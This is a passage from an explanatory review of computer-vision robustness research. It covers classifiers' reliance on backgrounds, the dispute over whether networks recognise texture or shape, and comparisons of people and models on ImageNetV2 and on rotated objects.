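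Animal detection transferred to new locations much better than classification did. Networks trained to draw a box around each animal scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar locations and 71 at new ones. The difference almost disappeared when they could use the best picture from each burst. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) built on this in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, where they proposed using a general detector to find the animals, then training a classifier for the new region on a small set of labelled pictures.

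### Swapping the backgrounds

Camera locations differ in many ways, so the only sure way to isolate the background's effect is to change the background and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet photographs in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle, with 450 test images each. A program then cut the object out of each picture and pasted it onto the background of another.

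Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could confuse a classifier regardless of what the new background shows. The team therefore made two versions of each picture. In one, the new background came from another picture of the same class, so a bird might move from one branch to another. In the other, it came from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both versions have the same flaws, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

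The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other trained only on ImageNet pictures from the nine broad classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

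The network trained on ImageNet lost 20 points of accuracy when objects were moved from their original images to random backgrounds. It lost 14 of those points even when the new background came from the object's own class, so only 6 depended on the kind of background. Without the same-class test, the whole 20-point drop would have looked like an effect of the background.

The network trained on nine classes depended far more on backgrounds. It lost 14 points when the background's class changed, and identified 44% of pictures from the background alone, when guessing would give 11%. Splitting the broad classes into finer ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, although broader classes might be expected to encourage reliance on backgrounds, since a lawn helps to tell dogs from fish but not a beagle from a whippet. More training pictures did not help noticeably either, and Xiao and colleagues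 did not explain the difference between the two networks.

Their most quoted figure, that misleading backgrounds can fool a classifier on 87.5% of objects, describes the worst case. For each of those objects, the team found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. A randomly chosen background does this much less often. Some backgrounds were unusually effective, though. One taken from an insect picture made a network classify about half of all the other objects as insects.

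Xiao and colleagues also estimated that, for 35% of pictures, the nine-class network needs the background to classify the picture correctly. They counted every picture that the network classified correctly in its original form but incorrectly with a random background. Some of those errors must have come from the pasting itself, so 35% is probably too high.

Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy were better both at using backgrounds and at resisting misleading ones, even though no one was directly rewarding that resistance. The gap between the two kinds of pasted picture was 13.6 points for a small network with 68% accuracy on ImageNet and 7.8 points for a network with 80%.

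The dependence also varies more by class than by network design. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on pictures with and without the cues that usually accompany each class. Models tended to lose accuracy on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. One would expect this if they had all learned the same associations from similar photographs.

### Backgrounds and vision-language models

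Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures, which are more numerous and varied than ImageNet's. But most captioned pictures of cows also show them in fields, so there is no obvious reason for the association between cows and fields to disappear.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tests CLIP, an OpenAI vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images, on pictures of the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, and it correctly identified only about 42% of spiders pictured on a beach. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the beach background was pushing CLIP towards the wrong answer.

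CounterAnimal applies the idea to real photographs. It was designed to expose weaknesses of CLIP models that ImageNet had not shown, according to *SwordBench* (2026). It contains pictures of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. The pictures are divided into those with a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and those with an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on dirt or grass. CLIP models score much lower on the pictures with uncommon backgrounds.

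Real photographs avoid the rough edges of pasted ones, but the two groups may differ in more than their backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each picture, then cropped out each object and put it on plain grey. For a large version of CLIP, this reduced the gap between the groups from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that backgrounds did not cause all of it.

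In that test, the researchers used the correct label to decide which outline was the animal, and this makes the task easier. Choosing the outline without the label made little difference, with a gap of 8.8 points. A second method left the background in place but marked the animal's outline for a modified CLIP, and the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This second result is weaker evidence because the background was still part of the modified model's input.

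More than half of the CounterAnimal gap may therefore come from photographs that are harder for other reasons. An animal on an unusual background may be further away, better camouflaged or in an unusual position. The 18-point difference for waterbirds is clearer evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds, because the birds themselves were the same.

It is less clear whether CLIP relies on misleading cues, such as backgrounds, more than supervised classifiers do. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models resist these cues better than linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and that larger CLIP models resist them better than smaller ones. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), researchers added random noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle pictures. Accuracy fell by 74 points for ResNet-50, 54 for CLIP, and only 31 for a supervised classifier with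 the same type of network as CLIP. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 pictures, and some of the loss may come from the models' unfamiliarity with noise rather than their reliance on the background.

### Tight crops of ImageNet photographs

Volkov and colleagues used the boxes from ReImageNet to test models on single objects cut from ImageNet photographs. They made 96,051 tight crops, covering 33% of the original picture on average, and ran a separate test using only the largest crop from each picture. They also made 38,628 expanded crops by enlarging each box as far as possible without touching another labelled object. These kept 82% of the picture on average.

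| Model | Whole picture | All tight crops | Largest crop only | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.4% | 58.0% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 (supervised) | 88.3% | 63.7% | 79.6% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP2-g (vision-language) | 89.0% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 59.7% | 69.8% | 65.8% |

On the tight crops, EVA-02 lost 33.5 points and Google's Gemma 4 lost 15.7. EVA-02 had led by 16 points on full images but was slightly behind on the crops. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised classifiers train on full images and get little training on small, tightly framed objects, while multimodal language models learn from more varied data.

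The loss of background is only one possible reason for these drops. On whole pictures, multi-label scoring accepts a prediction that matches any labelled object, so a model can succeed by recognising the easiest one. With the crops, it has to recognise each object separately, including somebody's T-shirt or the wheel of a distant car. Cropping also changes an object's size and resolution. An object that was 60 pixels wide becomes a blurred picture that fills the frame, unlike typical images in ImageNet's training set.

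The other two columns suggest that these factors matter a lot. With only the largest object from each picture, EVA-02's drop shrinks to 10.8 points and Gemma 4's to 5.6. EVA-02, the supervised classifier, still loses more, but the gap between the two drops is 5 points instead of 18. On the expanded crops, EVA-02 loses 13.6 points even though most of the surroundings are still there. Stricter marking and less prominent objects are likelier causes of that drop than missing context.

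Cropping had the opposite effect on ObjectNet, where it raised accuracy by at least 10 points. ImageNet's photographers had usually framed the object well, so a tighter crop removed useful surroundings and produced an unfamiliar close-up. Cropping ObjectNet's pictures made them more like the classifiers' training images. Both results fit the idea that a classifier does best when objects appear at the size and in the surroundings it was trained on.

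### When a background is good evidence

Using the background isn't necessarily a fault. People do it too, and Xiao and colleagues accept that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. They also trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so that it could learn nothing from the backgrounds. Its accuracy on pictures of this kind rose by 17 points, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, because their backgrounds contain real information about the object.

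In the cow and sea lion example, that information helps when the animal is a speck too small to identify by shape. Going by the scene then raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, as long as cows and sea lions appear in the same places as they did in the training photographs. On a coast where farmers graze their cattle on the beach, sand is weak evidence of which animal is in the photograph, and a classifier that still divides the odds of a cow by nine when the background is sand will make many avoidable mistakes.

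A classifier can therefore reasonably use a background as evidence if the background's association with the object holds wherever people will use the classifier, and if the classifier gives it no more weight than that association justifies. For example, a classifier for one fixed camera can safely learn that bobcats often cross a particular clearing, as long as the camera stays where it is. The background becomes a shortcut when the association fails in new places, as in Beery and colleagues' new locations, or when the classifier gives it more weight than a clearly visible object.

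Some mistakes also matter more than others. A biologist may care most about photographs of animals in unexpected places, which a classifier that relies on habitat is most likely to get wrong. These errors can have little effect on average accuracy. If 1% of cow photographs were taken on beaches, a classifier that missed every one of them would lose only one percentage point of accuracy on cows. With 50 images per class, ImageNet's validation set would more likely than not contain no such photograph.

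## Experiments on whether classifiers recognise texture or shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People usually identify such pictures by the outline, but a standard ResNet-50 labelled this one "Indian elephant".

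The CNNs in the title are convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results over many layers. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are all CNNs. Researchers had commonly assumed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that they rely mostly on texture, which other researchers were still disputing in 2026.

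### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on objects reduced to black silhouettes or line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But networks do badly on many unfamiliar kinds of picture, so this didn't prove that they needed texture. A better test would use pictures with as much fine detail as a photograph, in which the shape matched one kind of object and the texture matched another.

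To make these, the team used style transfer, which applies the fine patterns of one picture to another while keeping the second picture's outlines roughly in place. They combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 photographs of textures, such as fur or a crowd of bottles. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, including cat, car and clock, and the team used only photographs that four networks all classified correctly. This produced 1,280 pictures, including 1,200 whose shape and texture come from different categories.

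Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either cue. With $n_s$ shape answers and $n_t$ texture answers,

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

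The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, and networks give many of these. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%, but it named neither cue in 40% of the pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

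### Training on repainted photographs

Classifiers may rely on texture because it is an easy way to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches 9 pixels wide from images 224 pixels wide, and not how the patches fit together. It still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

The team then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. On these pictures the 9-pixel network reached only 10.0% accuracy, even after training on them, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The same design can therefore learn to favour either texture or shape, which suggests that the preference for texture comes from the training pictures.

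An ordinary network scored only 16.4% on the repainted pictures, whereas the network trained on those pictures scored 82.6% on normal photographs. This seems to show that recognising shape carries over to other kinds of images better than recognising texture. But the second network started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it had already been trained on normal photographs.

### How ordinary training favours texture

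Hermann and colleagues investigated whether classifiers favour texture because of how ImageNet's photographs are prepared for training. The usual method cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges that piece to full size. A small piece of a cat photograph may show fur but no outline. When the researchers used a fixed central crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

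They also altered some of the training pictures by distorting the colours, blurring them or adding noise, all of which make fine surface detail less reliable. The table shows the results as they combined these changes. The last column gives accuracy on drawings of ImageNet's classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
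| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with more altered pictures and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

These changes raised shape bias by almost 43 points without repainting. Changing the network's design usually had less effect. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets a network weigh different positions in the picture against each other, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Design still mattered somewhat, since with standard training AlexNet had a shape bias of 28.2% and VGG-16 only 11.2%.

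Convolutional networks can readily learn to recognise shape. Hermann and colleagues trained some on large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

Even a network that classifies images by texture contains information about shape. A simple classifier trained on the internal signals of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 could identify the shape in 66% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 81%, compared with about 6% for guessing. However, the network's final layers gave more weight to texture.

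### Three objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the original experiment:

- The "texture" taken from a photograph also includes colour and small shapes. A chair texture, for example, may contain recognisable pieces of chair.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every position will therefore get more evidence for the texture.
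- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives the second objection some support. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture became weaker, even though a silhouette's lack of inner contours should have made shape harder to use.

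People may have favoured shape partly because the textures were hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original pictures, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the original test for considering only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000 classes. They report that convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30% when only those 16 categories counted, but 4% and 21% when all classes counted. Shape bias calculated from these averages would be about 40% with the short list and 16% with the full one. The short list therefore probably made the networks look less biased towards texture than they were.

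### Preferring a cue and depending on it

Burgert and colleagues also argue that conflicting cues can't be used to measure how much a network needs each cue in ordinary photographs. For an imaginary network, a cat's shape might give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "cat" over "elephant", cat fur 60 to 1, and elephant skin 60 to 1 the other way. If the network multiplies these odds, it will call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, at 3 to 1. But if the fur is removed from an ordinary cat photograph without adding another texture, the shape still favours "cat" at 20 to 1. The network can therefore recognise cats without texture, even though it follows texture in every such conflict.

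Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on shape, texture and colour by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them, using 9 tiles to break up the overall shape and 36 to break up local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while largely preserving edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

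Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
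| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well with weakened texture but lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when they shuffled 36 image tiles. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, which includes longer training and more heavily altered pictures, the same design kept 62% of its accuracy. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Modern networks vary a lot, though, as EfficientNet kept only 24%, while DeiT, a vision transformer (a type of network built around attention), kept 73%.

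### How fair was the suppression test?

By the team's measures, the filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left only 18% of the shape. So a network that depended equally on both cues would probably have lost more accuracy from the shuffling.

The choice of pictures also made the test easier for the standard network. For most categories, the team picked the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These are likely to contain several strong cues, so weakening one reduces accuracy less. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, compared with 80% on the selected pictures. Part of this difference must come from the finer distinctions among 1,000 classes. Disrupting local shape still reduced accuracy more than weakening texture did, leaving 24% overall, and it had the larger effect in 88%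 of the classes.

Shuffling also creates straight edges where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing them onto unshuffled pictures. With 64 tiles, the edges alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, compared with 7% for full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the edges alone and 35% with shuffling. The edges therefore explain only part of the drop in both networks, though a large part in the older ResNet-50. Some modern training methods paste rectangles into pictures or blank out rectangular areas, which may get networks used to such edges.

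The results also depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When the team instead accepted the network's most probable category as its answer, accuracy with local shape disrupted rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which put ConvNeXtV2 almost level with people.

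Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count some of the same detail as local shape. In their tests, ResNet-50's accuracy held up well when the tiles were 75 pixels wide but collapsed when they were 37 pixels wide, which suggests that it uses some features larger than the smaller tiles, and not only fine surface grain. The 9-pixel network shows that a classifier can label many ImageNet images correctly using tiny patches, but an ordinary ResNet-50 does not necessarily work that way.

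### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure both treatments on a common scale. They note that shifting a picture by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measures Burgert and colleagues used, even though the object remains just as recognisable. Those measures therefore can't show whether two treatments do equal damage.

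Jiang and colleagues described each picture by simple statistics of its patterns and colours, calculated without a neural network. They then measured how well these statistics separated the 16 categories. Let $J$ be the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If a treatment halves $J$, the index is 0.5. The researchers weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the picture like a rubber sheet, which avoids cutting it into tiles. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which points back towards texture.

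The new scale probably isn't the main reason for the reversal. With one typical setting for each treatment and no matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping, and four of the five networks lost more from blurring than from warping. Much of the difference from Burgert and colleagues' results therefore seems to come from using different treatments. Blurring also softens outlines, so some of the accuracy loss may come from damage to shape. The index may also treat harmless changes as damage, because the researchers used up to 512 numbers per picture and fitted the scale to the same 800 clean pictures.

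Kim and colleagues avoided both conflict and suppression by showing each cue alone. Their shape pictures are white contours on black, and their texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside an object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A network's score for each picture is $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank it gives the correct class among all the classes, so ranking the correct class second gives a score of 0.5. Texture's share of ResNet-50's combined score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict pictures.

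That result is close to an even balance, but it shows how well the network can use each cue alone. A network could do equally well on both sets and still follow texture whenever the two cues conflict. The shapes and textures also come from different classes, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture, so the balance depends on which classes the researchers chose. They defend their test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference after training meant to encourage it, which is weaker support than an independent check.

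The original finding about images with conflicting texture and shape largely holds despite these criticisms, although those images exaggerate the difference between networks and people. Whether standard networks rely more on texture or on shape in ordinary photographs is unsettled, because the results vary with how experimenters alter the photographs.

### Does a higher shape bias help under distribution shift?

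Geirhos and colleagues thought that shape bias made networks more robust to distortion. Their network trained on repainted pictures coped better than the ordinary one with most of the distortions they tried, including noise and low contrast. But in a wider test with 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression, the network with 81% shape bias did slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50, with an average error score of 77.3 against 76.7. A network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures did best, at 69.3. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training pictures and not from shape bias itself. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that repainting can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

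Hermann and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Colour distortion, blur and noise raised accuracy on sketches by 7.4 points while shape bias rose to 36%. Further changes raised shape bias by another 26 points but raised accuracy on sketches by less than one point.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared models that shared one design but differed in training. It found that ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose, and that shape bias had no regular link to performance on other kinds of test. Hermann and colleagues instead compared different designs trained in the same way, and found that more accurate networks had a higher shape bias. This correlation across designs therefore doesn't show that raising a particular network's shape bias will make it more accurate.

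Some methods for reducing classifiers' bias towards texture may not change it. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) retested published methods in *BiasBed* and found that some made no significant difference.

Whether shape helps also depends on the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters covered a wider area, which encourages the use of shape. They retrained only the last layer of each network for each task. The shape-biased network scored higher than the standard one on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much lower on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines and different coats, so a network that neglects texture loses useful evidence. ImageNet's classes include 120 dog breeds, which may be one reason why ImageNet accuracy tends to fall as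 shape bias rises.

Relying more on shape than on texture is most likely to help a classifier when images lack the objects' usual textures, as sketches do. There is less reason to expect it to help with photographs like ObjectNet's, where a chair lying on its side has its usual texture but an unfamiliar outline.

### Vision-language models

In Burgert and colleagues' test, CLIP came closest to people. It kept 76% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, the same share as people, and 95% when texture was weakened. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, had a consistent bias towards shape on their new pictures. On the original conflict pictures, two of its three versions had no significant bias towards shape or texture.

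Training with language may be part of the reason some models prefer shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that it shifted models markedly from texture towards shape on small pictures in which the two conflict. But DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, also preferred shape in Kim and colleagues' test, so language can't be the only cause.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) shows that simple prompts can steer models that answer in words towards shape or texture, so a shape-bias figure for such a model means little without the prompt used to measure it. People also respond to instructions, but only partly. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

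*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested several vision-language models for preferences involving position, colour, fine detail and meaning. The preferences varied widely in direction and strength, and often differed from people's. Prompts could shift some preferences in either direction but failed on others, and specially trained inputs had a stronger effect. Cues other than texture and shape can also conflict. The paper cites evidence that words written in a picture readily influence CLIP's output, so the word "dog" written across a photograph of a cat may sway its answer.

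## People and machines tested on the same unfamiliar images

A classifier may score lower on new photographs because they are harder for anyone to identify. The most direct way to check is to show people the same photographs, as Shankar and colleagues did with ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Every classifier they tested lost accuracy on the newer set, while trained people lost almost none. Later researchers compared people with newer models on rotated objects, distorted photographs and silhouettes, and the models did better in some of those tests.

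### How five people learned the 1,000 classes

The experiment ran from November 2018 to January 2020. Three of the researchers, known as A, B and C, first reviewed classifiers' answers for 20,000 original validation images and 20,683 ImageNetV2 images and decided which labels were correct. After a six-month break, they and two colleagues, D and E, trained on other validation images.

The training targeted the weaknesses of the 2014 annotator, who had mixed up similar breeds and forgotten that some classes existed. The five labellers practised on groups of similar animals, such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays, and found out after each answer whether they were right. They wrote a 400-page guide to telling classes apart and consulted a judge of dog competitions with 20 years' experience. While labelling, they could look at 100 training pictures of any class, compared with 13 for the 2014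 annotator.

The test consisted of 1,000 original ImageNet images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, balanced across the classes and shuffled together. Each person labelled all 2,000 within 28 days. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image and 36 hours in total, though a single image could take up to 40 minutes.

The researchers scored everyone by multi-label accuracy. They had previously judged only the classifiers' answers, so they held a second review to judge the people's answers too. Reviewers could not look up their own answers, and the classifiers' answers were mixed in with the human ones.

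### Almost no drop for people

The table shows multi-label accuracy for the five people and three classifiers. FixRes, the best classifier in the study, had trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | All classes, original | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects only, original | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
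| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

No person's overall accuracy changed by as much as one point, and chance could explain changes that small in samples of 1,000 images. FixRes's accuracy fell by 5.9 points, give or take about 2.3, and its error rate more than doubled, from 4.5% to 10.4%.

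Starting close to 100% accuracy is probably not the only reason the people held steady on the new images. Person A made almost twice as many mistakes as FixRes on the original images, but A's error rate still rose only from 8.1% to 8.9% on the new ones.

The people were most accurate on the 590 classes of objects, which don't require knowing breeds or species. Person C exceeded 99% on both sets, with about five mistakes on the original objects and one on the new ones, while FixRes made about 30 and 64. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 classifiers in the wider study misclassified 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight.

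### What this does to the 2015 claim

Shankar and colleagues estimate that each of the five people was 3 to 9 points more accurate than the classifiers of early 2015, when Microsoft and Google announced that they had passed the human score. The companies had passed the published score, but it was one person's top-5 error and a poor guide to how accurate trained people could be with a single guess and fairer marking.

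Shankar and colleagues describe the best models of 2020 as on par with their best person, which may be slightly generous to the models. Person E beat FixRes by 1.8 points on the original images, or about 18 pictures, and a test comparing them picture by picture gave a p-value of 0.037. But E was picked as the best of five people after the results were in, which makes the lead look more significant than it is. The people's lead is much clearer on ImageNetV2, where all five beat FixRes.

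Two weaknesses of the study are that the participants all co-wrote the paper and that three of them had already seen the test images and their labels. The six-month break was meant to let those three forget. The results for D and E are a better check, because neither had seen any of the test images. Both beat FixRes on both sets and lost less than a point on ImageNetV2, so memory can't explain the main result.

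Bias in the marking is harder to rule out. The people who took the test also wrote the guide and decided which answers were correct. Hiding their answers from them prevented deliberate favouritism, but someone who had misunderstood a class could make the same mistake as a participant and as a reviewer. This would probably raise human scores on both sets by similar amounts, so it casts more doubt on the size of the human lead than on the finding that people's accuracy held steady.

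### How the result fits with the flawed match

Engstrom and colleagues showed that ImageNetV2's images are less clear examples of their classes than the original ImageNet images, and that this explains most of the classifiers' drop in top-1 accuracy. This appears to conflict with a study in which people found the two sets equally easy.

The two studies gave people different tasks. In Engstrom and colleagues' study, untrained crowd workers only had to tick the pictures that matched a class name, and they ticked the new pictures less often. A worker may leave a picture unticked because the object is small or because the worker has only a vague idea of the class. Someone who has studied the class, has 100 examples to consult and can spend half a minute on the picture will often still label it correctly. So a picture can be harder for crowd workers and classifiers without being harder for Person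 E.

Both findings can therefore be true. The new images did not perfectly match the original test set, but the people and classifiers in Shankar and colleagues' study were tested on the same new images, and only the classifiers were less accurate on them.

Another result supports a real difference between people and classifiers. Shankar and colleagues separately scored the images that people typically labelled within a minute, about three quarters of each set. On these images, FixRes's accuracy fell 3.9 points, from 96.2% on the original set to 92.3% on ImageNetV2, compared with 5.9 points on the full sets. Some shrinkage would be expected if some of the ImageNetV2 images were harder for everyone, but most of the drop remained. The five people scored between 97.5% and 99.7% on the same quickly labelled ImageNetV2 images.

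Everyone in this study was trained, however, and Shankar and colleagues leave open whether untrained people would maintain their accuracy as well. The crowd workers' ticks fell by 4.5 points between the two sets, which suggests untrained people might also lose some accuracy.

### Objects in unusual poses

ImageNetV2 contains the same kinds of photograph as ImageNet. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested a larger change. They used 3D models of 51 objects, each from a different ImageNet class, and rendered them upright and rotated, with no background. Any loss of accuracy on the rotated images must therefore come from the rotation.

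To find difficult poses, the researchers rendered each object at 180 random rotations and tested EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier, on the pictures. For each object, they kept one picture that the classifier got right and, if there was one, one it got wrong. People and models then chose between two names for each picture, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses.

Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the other half saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed each picture to interrupt further processing. All participants then repeated the task with no time limit, taking about two seconds per picture. The five image classifiers in the table, which did not include EfficientNet, had all been tuned to ImageNet's classes.

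| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The classifiers scored 67.1% on the rotated objects, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise an object, they recognised only about a third of the objects. People with enough time recognised nearly all of them.

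The choice of pictures put the classifiers at a disadvantage, because EfficientNet, a similar network, had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. It fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, and people with unlimited time were still close to 100%. That comparison is fairer but not quite neutral, because the wrong option was always one that a network had rated as plausible.

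The time limits affected the human score as much as anything else in the experiment. At 40 milliseconds, people barely outperformed the classifiers on rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recognising an object in an odd pose takes extra mental steps, such as feedback between areas of the brain, and that the flickering pattern interrupts them. An ordinary classifier does the same fixed amount of processing for every picture, so extra viewing time doesn't help it.

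Even when their scores were close, people and classifiers failed on different pictures. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people given 40 milliseconds got it right. The classifiers had no trouble with a jellyfish that looks like a lampshade at a glance, but people did.

Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people who had no time limit. This may be because it was better trained, or because it could process the two names together with the picture, which the classifiers could not do. But the 3D models were available online and may have been in its training data.

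### Distortions that web-trained models have not seen

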